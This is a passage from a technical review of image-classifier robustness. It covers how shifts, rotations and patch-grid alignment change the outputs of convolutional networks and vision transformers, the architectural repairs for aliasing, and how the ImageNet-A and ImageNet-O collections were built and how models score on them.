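A search that follows the gradient can miss harmful angles and shifts because of the shape of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that always climbs stops at the nearest peak, even if the network still labels the image correctly there. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. A network may also fail on a photograph at one angle, succeed at a slightly larger one and fail again beyond it.

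Earlier work on attacks that change individual pixels found, by contrast, that different starting points lead to peaks of similar height, so following the gradient reliably finds a strong attack. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that low peaks are such an obstacle for shifts and rotations because the search covers only three numbers, which leaves few ways around them. But having so few numbers also makes it possible to search exhaustively, which is infeasible for pixel changes.

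A network reported to withstand rotations may still fail on most photographs in a plain grid search if it was tested only with gradient search.

### What the additional training achieved

Engstrom and colleagues first added random rotations and shifts from the same range to the training images. This raised worst-case accuracy from 26% to 96% on MNIST and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by ten percentage points.

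Next, they drew ten random transformations for each training image and trained only on the one with the highest loss. Training took about six times as long. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet rose to 52.8%, and this time accuracy on unaltered photographs did not fall.

Another remedy, which needs no new training, is to classify several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input and return the most common label. This raised the standard ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2% but lowered the standard MNIST network's from 26.0% to 18.8%, presumably because wrong labels outnumber correct ones when a network fails on most transformations. Combining the vote with the harder training gave the best results, with 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is still about 20 points below the accuracy on unaltered photographs, and later repairs use other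 methods.

Training against crafted pixel changes gave no protection. An MNIST network trained that way had a worst-case accuracy of 1.2% under rotations and shifts, compared with 26% for an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10 the two were about equally bad. When Engstrom and colleagues applied pixel changes and rotations together, the drops in accuracy roughly added up. Resistance to one kind of change is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to the other, and natural transformations are not just a mild form of the pixel attack.

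### Whether the borders are to blame

A sceptic can object that nobody photographs a dog at 100 pixels on a black background. The networks were not trained on such pictures, so their failures may be due more to the experimenter's choice of images than to a weakness in the networks.

Azulay and Weiss accept the premise and reply by distinguishing two kinds of stability. A fully shift-invariant system gives the same answer to any pattern and its shifted copy, even if it has never encountered anything similar. One example is a classifier that uses only a picture's power spectrum, meaning how much of each frequency the picture contains. A partially invariant system is stable only for patterns like those in its training set. The border tests show that the networks are not fully invariant, and strange pictures are a fair way to test that. Azulay and Weiss also note that some ImageNet photographs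 already have black borders.

Fukushima and others expected the convolutional design to provide stability for every pattern, and the reply holds up as a defence of the claim that it doesn't. It is weaker as a defence of the 30% figure, because readers will take "a one-pixel shift changes 30% of answers" to describe ordinary photographs. For those, the crop test gives a better estimate, 5% to 14% in the networks tabulated above. Even the crop test has a small flaw, because moving the window adds a strip of new content at one edge and removes a strip at the other. But the typicality experiment used no borders and still reached almost 30% for the least typical photographs, so black pixels alone can't explain the high rates.

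A related objection is that rotating or shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame, and the missing content could cause the failures. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by padding each picture with enough black to keep all of it in view and training networks on the padded pictures. Accuracy did not recover as this explanation predicts. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 15.4%, half of what it had been with cropping, and on CIFAR-10 it rose only from 2.8% to 6.6%.

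On CIFAR-10 only, they also replaced the black filling with a mirror image of the picture's edge. The standard network's worst-case accuracy was 8.1% with black filling and 5.4% with mirrored filling, so the black filling did not cause its failures. But the filling mattered for the networks trained on rotations and shifts. One trained with black filling had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% with black filling and 40.6% with mirrored filling, and one trained with mirrored filling showed the reverse pattern. The additional training had made the networks stable for rotated pictures with a particular kind of edge, which is the partial invariance that Azulay and Weiss describe.

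### Patch grids in 2026

These figures all describe convolutional networks from roughly 2015 to 2018, but Shifman and Weiss (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that one-pixel shifts still affect much newer models. Many newer models are vision transformers, and several 2026 studies have measured how much these models' output depends on where a picture falls on their patch grid.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PPOM*, ran the experiments most similar to the older ones. They used four existing methods to adapt CLIP, a model that classifies a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes, to 11 datasets. CLIP's vision transformer cut the images into patches 16 pixels wide. Shifting the test photographs sideways by a few pixels made the predictions disagree substantially more often. In one example the researchers chose as an illustration, the classifier was wrong at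 13 of 16 horizontal positions.

Wang and colleagues then averaged the class scores over nine placements, the original and eight others half a patch away. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points, depending on the adaptation method. Shifts could still change answers often despite the small gain, because corrected answers and new errors largely cancel in an accuracy figure. Ercan found gains of similar size in most pixel-level tasks. The largest was 3.75 points, in matching the same point across two images.

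Vision-language models combine an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, with a language model that answers questions about the picture. Several groups have tested them on synthetic images, where they can control exactly how the content lines up with the encoder's patch grid. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew square grids of coloured cells in an image of fixed size and varied only the number of cells. They took the encoders from two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and trained a small classifier (a probe) to read the colour of each cell from the encoder's output. With three colours, guessing gives 33% accuracy.

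Accuracy generally fell as the cells became smaller, but not evenly. It peaked with a 32 by 32 grid, where each patch contains one cell, and again at 48 by 48, where three cells span two patches. At 64 by 64 each patch contains four cells, yet accuracy was lower than at some neighbouring sizes that don't line up with the patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the position of individual cells. The probe read a cell best when it lay wholly inside a patch, less well when it touched a patch border, and worst when the border cut through it. Every cell in the 64 by 64 grid touches a border, while the grids that don't line up include some cells that don't touch one.

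| Cells in the image | InternVL3.5-8B encoder | Qwen3-VL-8B encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 100% | 100% |
| 48 by 48 | 98.8% | 72.3% |
| 64 by 64 | 69.3% | 54.8% |

These percentages describe what a probe can recover from the encoder, and the full models do much worse. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to write out a 12 by 12 grid, it got 35% of the cells right, hardly better than guessing. The probe still read a 20 by 20 grid almost perfectly, so most of the loss on the 12 by 12 grid happens after the encoder. The experiment doesn't show how much the patch borders affect the answers a user would get.

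Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, found that GPT and Claude models often miscount the cells of a coloured grid when the cell edges coincide with patch borders, because no patch then contains an edge. An alignment that makes colours easier to read can therefore make cells harder to count. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) describes a test with DeepSeek-OCR, a model for reading text in images. When the image was moved in two-pixel steps within the width of one patch, the model correctly read some text it had been getting wrong, provided a suitable position was found. Because this test looks for the best position, whereas Engstrom and colleagues looked for the worst, it overstates how well the model would read a randomly placed page.

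*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) also reports that shifting the image can flip the answers of vision-language models. The flips seem more likely to come from a change in how the image lines up with the patches than from any large distortion.

The effects of rescaling are harder to interpret in these models than they were in 2018, because some of the models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, adapt the number of patches to the image size. Enlarging a picture slightly can then change both the pixels and the patch layout, and *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) points out that only controlled comparisons can show how much each contributes to an unstable answer.

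## What repairs to the network achieve

If aliasing makes networks change their predictions after a one-pixel shift, a network without aliasing should not change them. Several groups have tested this explanation by building networks that remove some or all of the aliasing. The usual measure is consistency, the share of images that keep their top-1 prediction under a randomly chosen small shift. Consistency depends on how the shift treats the edges of the picture. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. A crop shift moves the cropping window, as in the one-pixel crop test described earlier, and changes the content at the edges much as a slight turn of the camera would. Some repairs that work perfectly for cyclic shifts work only partly for crop shifts.

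### Blurring before the stride

Max-pooling with a stride of two takes the larger value of each neighbouring pair at every position, then keeps every second result. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, inserted a blur between these two steps. For example, ordinary max-pooling turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but gives 1, 1, 1, 1 if the row is shifted by one place. With the blur, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The individual values still differ, but both rows now sum to 3, whereas before they summed to 2 and 4. For a convolution with a stride of two, Zhang runs the filter at every position, applies the ReLU, blurs the output, and then keeps every second result.

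Zhang also checked where a network loses stability. He shifted CIFAR-10 pictures cyclically and compared the feature maps of a VGG network layer by layer. Up to the first subsampling step, the maps of a shifted picture were exact shifted copies of the originals. After that step, they matched exactly only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled that number, as the sampling argument predicts.

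On CIFAR-10, a blur five values wide raised the consistency of a VGG network trained without shifted pictures from 88.1% to 96.3%, and one seven wide raised it to 98.1%. When the training included random shifts, consistency was already 96.6% without the blur. The widest blur raised it to 98.8%, while accuracy on shifted pictures fell from 93.8% to 93.2%. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where the five-wide blur raised the consistency of ResNet50 under crop shifts by 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points.

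Zhang expected the blur to reduce accuracy because it discards detail, but ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Reduced aliasing is one possible cause, but Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that an added filter also changes how training signals flow back through the network, enlarges the area each unit draws on and smooths the nonlinear functions. To separate these effects, they put filters only where the network cannot learn a blur, such as at the one-by-one filters in the skip connections. Their version beat Zhang's with fewer and smaller filters, and adding filters where they weren't needed in theory lowered performance. Aliasing therefore seems to do some harm to accuracy as well as to stability.

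Azulay and Weiss tested three of Zhang's blurred ImageNet networks themselves and found only a modest improvement. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, a one-pixel shift changed about 15% of answers, compared with 18% to 20% for the ordinary PyTorch networks in their main experiment. When they shifted the crop instead, the blurred networks were stable on photographs resembling the training set, but up to 20% of answers changed on the least typical ones.

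*Frequency Pooling* (2021) criticises Zhang's blur because it leaves some aliasing and does not make the maps shift exactly with the input. The paper proposes a subsampling step and proves that it is the best anti-aliasing step for reconstructing the original signal. Even an ideal filter cannot guarantee stable answers, however, as the earlier ReLU example showed.

### Removing the stride

The most direct test of the explanation is a network that never skips positions. Azulay and Weiss trained two AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy. The prediction of the network without subsampling never changed when they moved a picture, even if they first shrank it to a size not used in training and put it on a black background.

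Three ResNet50s were also trained to test whether training alone could make the network as stable as removing the stride did. One was trained on unaltered pictures, another on pictures shrunk to random sizes and placed at random positions on a black background, and a third on randomly enlarged and cropped pictures. Training on altered pictures improved stability mainly within the range of sizes and positions used in training, whereas removing the stride made the network stable for all kinds of picture.

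An accuracy of 80% is low for CIFAR-10, where ordinary ResNets exceed 90%, and the method suits 32-by-32-pixel images far better than large photographs. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that the stride is the main cause of the instability, at least when the object is away from the border.

### Letting the picture choose the grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found a way to get exact stability with less computation. A stride of two can keep either the odd or the even positions of a row, and ordinary networks always keep the same set. A shift of one pixel moves every value into the other set. If the network instead chose a set by its content, it would keep the same values after the shift.

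Their rule is to keep the set of positions whose values have the greatest energy, meaning the largest sum of squares. In the earlier example of the blurred spike, one set holds the values 4 and 4, with an energy of 32, and the other holds 1, 6 and 1, with an energy of 38. The rule keeps 1, 6, 1 wherever the spike lies, and a ReLU with a threshold of 5 then gives 0, 1, 0. With a fixed grid, the response vanished for one of the two spike positions. An image has four possible grids for a stride of two, and the network compares their energies summed over all channels so that every channel uses the same grid. If the network ends in global average pooling and wraps its maps around at the edges, its class scores are exactly the same for every cyclic shift by whole pixels.

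On ImageNet, with random cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels, an ordinary ResNet-18 had a consistency of 80.4%. The best blurred version reached 87.9%, and the version that chose its own grid reached 100%, even with random weights before training. Its accuracy was also higher than the ordinary network's, at 67.1% compared with 64.9%. When Chaman and Dokmanić also added a blur, consistency failed on a handful of the 50,000 test images because two grids had exactly equal energy.

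These networks still alias, because nothing smooths the values before sampling and the kept values mix fast and slow waves as before. Aliasing alone is therefore not enough to change an answer, but aliasing combined with a grid fixed to the frame does change it when the picture moves. The flips under cyclic shifts disappeared even though the network could still learn the same kind of features, which supports the earlier point that a flipped label is weak evidence about the features a network has learned.

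Perfect consistency also doesn't mean that a network recognises pictures correctly. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, the networks with adaptive grids kept a consistency of 100%, while a blurred network fell from 98.2% to 89.2% and one trained on random shifts from 97.8% to 84.9%. But all of them classified fewer than half of the upside-down pictures correctly. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give the extreme example of a network that outputs zero for every picture, which is perfectly invariant but useless. They replace the energy rule with one that the network learns from data, which keeps the guarantee and lets training determine which grid suits the task.

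### Nonlinear functions that add no aliasing

Another approach keeps the fixed grid and changes the nonlinear functions. A ReLU has a sharp corner, so it creates waves of arbitrarily high frequency, but squaring a wave creates only a constant and a wave of twice the frequency. In the earlier example with an ideal filter, a network that squared its values and summed them would get 1 for both positions of the spike.

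Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem extending this to all higher whole-number powers. The same example contradicts it for cubes, which sum to 1 in one case and 0.5 in the other. Cubing can triple a wave's frequency, making it too high for the grid to represent. To fix this, the network first fills in values between the samples to make the map denser, then applies the nonlinear function, removes the waves that the original grid cannot represent, and returns to that grid.

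In 2023, Hagay Michaeli, Tomer Michaeli and Daniel Soudry built a convolutional network on this principle, the Alias-Free Convnet (AFC), which uses polynomials in place of the usual nonlinear functions. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) explain in *Alias-Free ViT* that the polynomials make the consistency exact even for shifts by a fraction of a pixel. The adaptive grid is not exactly consistent under such shifts, because a half-pixel shift produces values that were not on any grid of the original picture.

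Their 2025 work extends the idea to vision transformers, where attention creates an additional problem. Standard attention compares patches with one another, and a shift of less than a patch changes the contents of every patch, so the softmax produces different mixing weights. Michaeli and Soudry instead use a form of attention that compares channels. To compare two channels, the network multiplies their maps position by position and adds up the products. If both maps move by the same amount, the total stays the same, so the weights for mixing the channels don't depend on where the object is. The mixed maps move along with the picture.

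They also replaced the single large step that cuts the image into patches with several small convolutions, each with a filter before its stride, and left out the patches' position codes. In a smaller version of the network, dropping these codes raised accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%.

| Network (ImageNet) | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel cyclic shifts | Consistency, half-pixel cyclic shifts | Training time |
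|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer (XCiT-Small) | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| With adaptive grid | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free version | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version falls just short of 100% consistency because Michaeli and Soudry kept a smooth relative of the ReLU. Using polynomials instead made the smaller network almost perfectly consistent but lowered its accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. They also measured worst-case accuracy by trying every whole-pixel cyclic shift of up to six pixels on each picture. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while the alias-free network's fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. The alias-free network takes seven times as long to train, mostly because of the filtering, which current graphics processors handle slowly.

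### Why stability under cyclic shifts does not carry over

Cameras don't produce cyclic shifts, so Chaman and Dokmanić also trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary zero padding and tested them with crop shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. The table gives the consistency of a ResNet-18 under both kinds of shift.

| ResNet-18 version (CIFAR-10) | Cyclic shifts | Crop shifts |
|---|---|---|
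| Ordinary | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Blur before the stride | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive grid | 100% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive grid and blur | 100% | 96.3% |

The guarantee for cyclic shifts holds because the shifted picture contains exactly the same pixels as the original, in the same circular order. A crop shift replaces a row or column at the edge. Chaman and Dokmanić note that each layer amplifies the resulting differences and spreads them inward, so even a network without stride loses its invariance. With an adaptive grid, if two grids have nearly equal energy, a few new border pixels can also change which has more, and the network then keeps a different set of values throughout the feature map.

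No design could remove the problem entirely. If a photograph of a dog sits beside one of a cat, a window can slide from the first to the second one pixel at a time. A classifier that never changed its answer under a one-pixel crop shift would have to give both the same label. Any two photographs can be joined this way, so only a classifier that gives every picture the same label can be exactly invariant to crop shifts. A person must also switch from "dog" to "cat" somewhere along the way. A network's failures are odd because it may switch while the dog is still fully in view.

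The alias-free transformer seems to help with crop shifts, even though its guarantees don't cover them. When Michaeli and Soudry tested all crop shifts of up to six pixels, it stayed more accurate than the ordinary version, the adaptive-grid version and three transformers of other designs.

### One-pixel crop shifts in models trained on very large collections

Some researchers expected the problem to disappear with enough data, without any special design. Shifman and Weiss tested this idea and the cyclic designs on the same pictures. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside the frame for every crop. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 window, and moved the window by one to nine pixels.

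The models trained on very large collections were open-CLIP, which learned from two billion image-text pairs, and DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. Shifman and Weiss compared them with AFC and with two networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way, ResNet50 and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt. For each shift, they checked whether the label changed and whether the model's internal description of the picture, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers, was still closer to that of the original photograph than to those of 1,300 others of the same class.

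The second question is much stricter because the 1,300 candidates might all show golf balls, and several may be almost equally close, so a tiny change in the numbers can change which one is nearest. For one photograph of a lens cap held by a baby, DINOv2's nearest neighbour alternated between four training images as the window moved, and all four resembled the original. The table gives the share of photographs for which the answer stayed the same after a one-pixel shift, for both a random shift and the most damaging one.

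| Model | Same label, random | Same label, worst | Same neighbour, random | Same neighbour, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| open-CLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

Shifman and Weiss open with the finding that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of test images in the best models. That figure comes from the last column, where DINOv2 fails on 37.6% of photographs and open-CLIP on 43.0%. The column measures failures of the nearest neighbour under the worst one-pixel shift. DINOv2's label changes for 2.4% of photographs under a random shift and for 6.5% under the worst one. The nearest neighbour still matters for software that uses the representations for other purposes, such as searching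 for similar images.

Models trained on very large image collections did not produce visibly more stable labels. DINOv2 is about as stable as ConvNeXt-L, which has nearly the same accuracy, and open-CLIP is about as stable as ResNet50. Shifman and Weiss observe that label stability partly follows accuracy. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training data, because the models also differ in design and open-CLIP's accuracy comes from a different kind of read-out. It does rule out the claim that training on billions of images is enough to keep a model's labels unchanged under one-pixel transformations.

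AFC did best, although its guarantee covers only cyclic shifts. It kept the same label under 99.1% of random one-pixel crop shifts, which suggests that the alias-free design removes much of the instability not caused by borders. But the worst one-pixel shift still changed its nearest neighbour for about one photograph in ten.

Comparing random with worst-case shifts also shows that DINOv2's label changes are concentrated in a minority of photographs. A window can move by one pixel in eight directions, counting diagonals. If DINOv2's 2.4% chance of a changed label applied independently to each direction, the label would change in at least one direction for about 18% of photographs. The actual figure is 6.5%, and for these photographs the label changes in about three of the eight directions on average. With shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2 kept its label through all 360 possible moves for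 84.2% of photographs. For the remaining 15.8%, roughly a quarter of the moves changed it.

Neighbouring shifts produce nearly the same picture, so some clustering is unavoidable. But the pattern fits the earlier finding that instability depends on how typical a photograph is. A fixed minority of photographs lies close to the boundary between two labels, and most of the rest are stable. Shifman and Weiss also found DINOv2 less stable on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often mislabel.

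### Choosing the crop before classifying

Shifman and Weiss's own repair does not change the network. It scores every 140 by 140 pixel window of the 224 by 224 input, using only the pixels inside that window, and passes the highest-scoring window to the classifier. If the picture moves by one pixel, nearly all of the same windows are still there with the same scores, so the classifier usually receives exactly the same input.

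The guarantee follows from counting. A 140-pixel window fits into 224 pixels in 85 places, so there are 85 × 85 windows in a picture. Taken together, the picture and its one-pixel shifts contain 87 × 87 different windows, of which 83 × 83 appear in every version. If the highest score is equally likely to fall on any window, it falls on a shared one with probability (83/87)², or 91%. For a picture of width *n*, a window of width *k* and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that no shift changes the chosen window is at least

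((*n* − *k* + 1 − 2Δ) / (*n* − *k* + 1 + 2Δ))²

The actual stability is higher than the formula guarantees, because a good classifier often gives the same label to two different windows. A smaller window raises the guaranteed stability but shows the classifier less of the picture. The guarantee falls quickly as shifts get larger, to only 42% at nine pixels.

The window does not have to contain the object for the argument to hold. Shifman and Weiss tried two scoring rules. One multiplies the window by a fixed pattern of random numbers and takes a remainder. The other uses a filter that responds to blobs, a crude way to find an object. With the blob filter, DINOv2 kept its label under the worst one-pixel shift for 98.8% of photographs, up from 93.5%, and its nearest neighbour for 95.1%, up from 62.4%. The random rule did almost as well. A procedure that ignores what the picture shows can therefore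 provide most of the missing stability, so stability is a poor sign of human-like recognition.

The loss of accuracy varies between models. DINOv2 fell from 84.1% to 82.4% with the blob filter and to 82.7% with the random rule. ConvNeXt-T, a smaller convolutional network, fell from 78.3% to about 73% with either rule, and ConvNeXt-L lost roughly as much. Shifman and Weiss argue that selecting windows of the usual 224 pixels from the full 256-pixel photograph could avoid any loss of accuracy. By their formula, however, this would guarantee only 78% robustness to one-pixel shifts.

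The method also works with cyclic shifts if the windows may wrap around the edges. Every shift then produces the same set of windows, so the guarantee becomes 100%. DINOv2's accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set was 83.9% with this version and 84.1% without it. The method covers only whole-pixel shifts, not camera movements that shift the image by a fraction of a pixel.

### Averaging over patch grids

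Ercan averages over four views of the picture instead of selecting one, with each view using a different placement of a vision transformer's patch grid. The method pads the picture with a mirror image of its edges, then realigns the four outputs with the original pixels and averages them.

The small gains described earlier also appeared at the borders between objects, where a patch is most likely to contain two things. DINOv2's score on pixels within five pixels of a border rose from 24.5 to 26.4 out of 100 on real street scenes, after training on computer-generated ones. The typical error of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in estimating depth from photographs of rooms fell from 0.651 to 0.628.

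The effect of averaging depends on where in the network it happens. Ercan averaged the patch descriptions from several grid positions before the transformer processed them, which needs only one run of the main network, and the score on street scenes fell from 51.9 to 44.5. Averaging the final outputs instead raised the score from 51.9 to 52.8. Early averaging acts as a blur and destroys detail that the later layers need. The same loss of detail limits how strongly a designer can blur before a stride.

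Averaging over four grid positions reduces the dependence on the grid without removing it. Removing it completely for whole-pixel shifts, ignoring borders, would require averaging over every position, and a 16-by-16-pixel patch has 256 of them. Running the network four times already raises the time per image from 21 to 88 milliseconds.

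## Photographs kept because a classifier got them wrong

The repairs to strides and patch grids keep a network's answer from changing when the picture moves, but that answer can still be wrong. Some ordinary photographs get a wrong label wherever the cropping window falls. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known collection of them, ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

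### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues began with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They wanted to avoid minor errors like calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier. For each class they downloaded photographs from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a site where users post and label pictures of wildlife. They needed new photographs because ImageNet's test set was too small, and filtering it would have left some classes with none.

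The filter consisted of two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one of them trained further on the 200 classes alone. Both classified ten crops of every photograph. A photograph was removed if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% of its score. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were frequent, so a second step kept at most 15 photographs of each. Over several months, graduate students who had memorised the list of classes then picked out clear photographs that showed only one class.

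The numbers for dragonflies, all from iNaturalist, show how much each step discarded.

| Step | Photographs left | Share of the downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Download | 81,413 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Limit on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Choice by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

The filter therefore kept about one photograph in nine. The error rate on a single crop must have been higher, because the filter kept a photograph only if both networks got it wrong on all ten crops. On the other hand, some of the 8,925 probably had a wrong label or no recognisable dragonfly, and those shouldn't count as classifier errors.

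The limit of 15 photographs per confusion removed five in six of the remaining photographs, so a small number of confusions accounted for most of the failures. The 1,452 shortlisted photographs still include at least 97 different confusions. ImageNet-A covers this variety but not in realistic proportions, because a rare confusion can have as many photographs as a common one. The final 80 photographs are weak evidence of how common such pictures are, since hundreds more would have qualified if the students had had the time.

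### Unsure of the right class, or sure of a wrong one

The 15% rule concerns only the score of the right class, so it doesn't require the network to be confident in its wrong answer. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from ImageNet-A using ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. For a stingray, the network gave "volcano" 87.8% and "stingray" 3%. For a garter snake, it gave "stone wall" 32.2% and "garter snake" 0.05%. Both photographs would meet the 15% rule, but the network was confident only in its error on the stingray. The way ImageNet-A was built therefore doesn't ensure that every photograph in it is a high-confidence mistake, though the collection has been described that way.

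ImageNet-O, which Hendrycks and colleagues built alongside ImageNet-A, does select for confident errors. They started with ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection, and removed every image belonging to the usual 1,000 classes. They kept the remaining photographs that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, then chose 2,000 of them by hand. One example is a Tyrannosaurus, which looks much like a triceratops, one of the 1,000 classes.

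These pictures show nothing on the classifier's list of classes, so the test measures whether the classifier is less confident about them than about ordinary photographs. It mixes the 2,000 pictures with 10,000 ordinary validation photographs, 50 from each of 200 classes, and ranks all 12,000 by the classifier's confidence, lowest first. The score is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of pictures flagged so far that are off the list) against recall (the share of off-list pictures flagged so far). Perfect separation scores 100%, and random ranking scores 16.7%, since 2,000 of the 12,000 pictures are off the list. ResNet-50, whose design was also used to help select the pictures, scores 16.2%, so its confidence did not help to identify them.

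As with the static-like fooling images, the network has no output for "none of these". ImageNet-O is therefore much better evidence about whether a classifier's confidence is meaningful than about whether it recognises objects as people do.

### How far the failures carry over to other networks

This procedure does not guarantee that networks other than the two used for filtering will fail on ImageNet-A. Typical classifiers get at least 90% right on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. If different networks made unrelated errors, the other networks would do about as well on ImageNet-A, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that they did much worse.

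| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained afresh | 2.17% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| VGG16 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-50 trained against crafted pixel changes | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix (pasting parts of pictures into others) | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

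Random guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5% accuracy. DenseNet-121 and VGG16 do no better than a new ResNet-50, although they have different designs and were not used to filter the photographs. This is good evidence for what Hendrycks and colleagues call shared weaknesses, at least among networks of that generation. By contrast, they say, crafted pixel changes mostly fool only networks from the same family.

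Training on images altered to fool the classifier lowered the score slightly, from 2.17% to 1.68%. Such training also gave no protection against rotations. Training first on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million photographs in 21,000 classes, roughly ten times the usual data, added nine points. Larger networks and design changes added more, though the source of the gain isn't always clear. For example, DeiT's training recipe included blending pairs of pictures, which by itself had raised a ResNet-50's score to 6.6%.

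Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. Accuracy stayed below 2%. This result is less damning than it sounds, because 80% of the set is only about 30 photographs per class and they had built the set to make the mistakes as varied as possible.

The table is not a fair comparison of ResNet-50 with the other models, because photographs were kept only if ResNet-50 got them wrong. If DeiT had been used for the filtering instead, it would score zero, and some of its 26-point lead over ResNet-50 would presumably disappear or reverse.

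A similar collection for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, shows this bias more clearly. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, ran a detector called EfficientDet-D7 over about 1.9 million labelled photographs. They kept pictures in which it was more than 80% confident about an object that was wrongly named or had no matching box in the labels. This rule, which is closer to ImageNet-O's than to ImageNet-A's, yielded 43,860 pictures. Human annotators then removed every case with a wrong label, a bad box, or a blurred or half-hidden object, which left only 18% of the pictures. The contents of a filtered set can therefore depend heavily on the people who clean it.

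EfficientDet-D7 scored 53.4 out of 100 on a standard test and 13.6 on the new set, a drop of 74.5%. An older detector, Faster R-CNN, fell by only 36.3%, from 21.2 to 13.5. Lau and colleagues conclude that recent progress has not made detectors more robust. But some of D7's larger drop comes from using it to select the images. The smaller EfficientDet-D4 scored lower than D7 on the standard test (49.3) but higher on the new set (15.0).

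### Where the 90% for people comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) repeat this estimate in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* as evidence that people recognise these photographs easily.

This human baseline is weak. *Natural Adversarial Examples* gives the estimate in one sentence and does not report how many people answered, how many pictures they saw, how long they saw them for, or whether they had seen them before. The students who answered had also memorised the classes. Students picked the photographs for being clear, so a picture that stumped them would probably have been left out. Some of the gap between ResNet-50 and people therefore comes from selecting photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong and people find clear.

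Li and colleagues ran a better-documented test on a derived set described below. They recruited four adults aged 20 to 24, trained them on three example photographs per class, and required 90% accuracy on 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two of the four failed and dropped out, so some people found even ordinary photographs hard to sort into 200 classes. The other two labelled 600 hard photographs and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. They could look back at the training photographs as they worked, but rarely did.

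Two people are too few to represent human vision, and these two had passed a test that half the candidates failed. Still, they did far better than the best network in the comparison, which scored 49.57% on the whole derived set. Both people failed on 47 of the 600 pictures. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about 29, so some of the photographs are hard for people too. The networks were also most accurate on photographs that both people recognised and least accurate on those that neither did.

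### What goes wrong in the pictures

After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of mistake. Some come from the background. The networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, presumably because they appear together in the training photographs. Other mistakes come from colour and texture, as when a dragonfly's surface pattern resembles that of something else. One picture labelled "banana" with high confidence was labelled correctly after its colours were changed.

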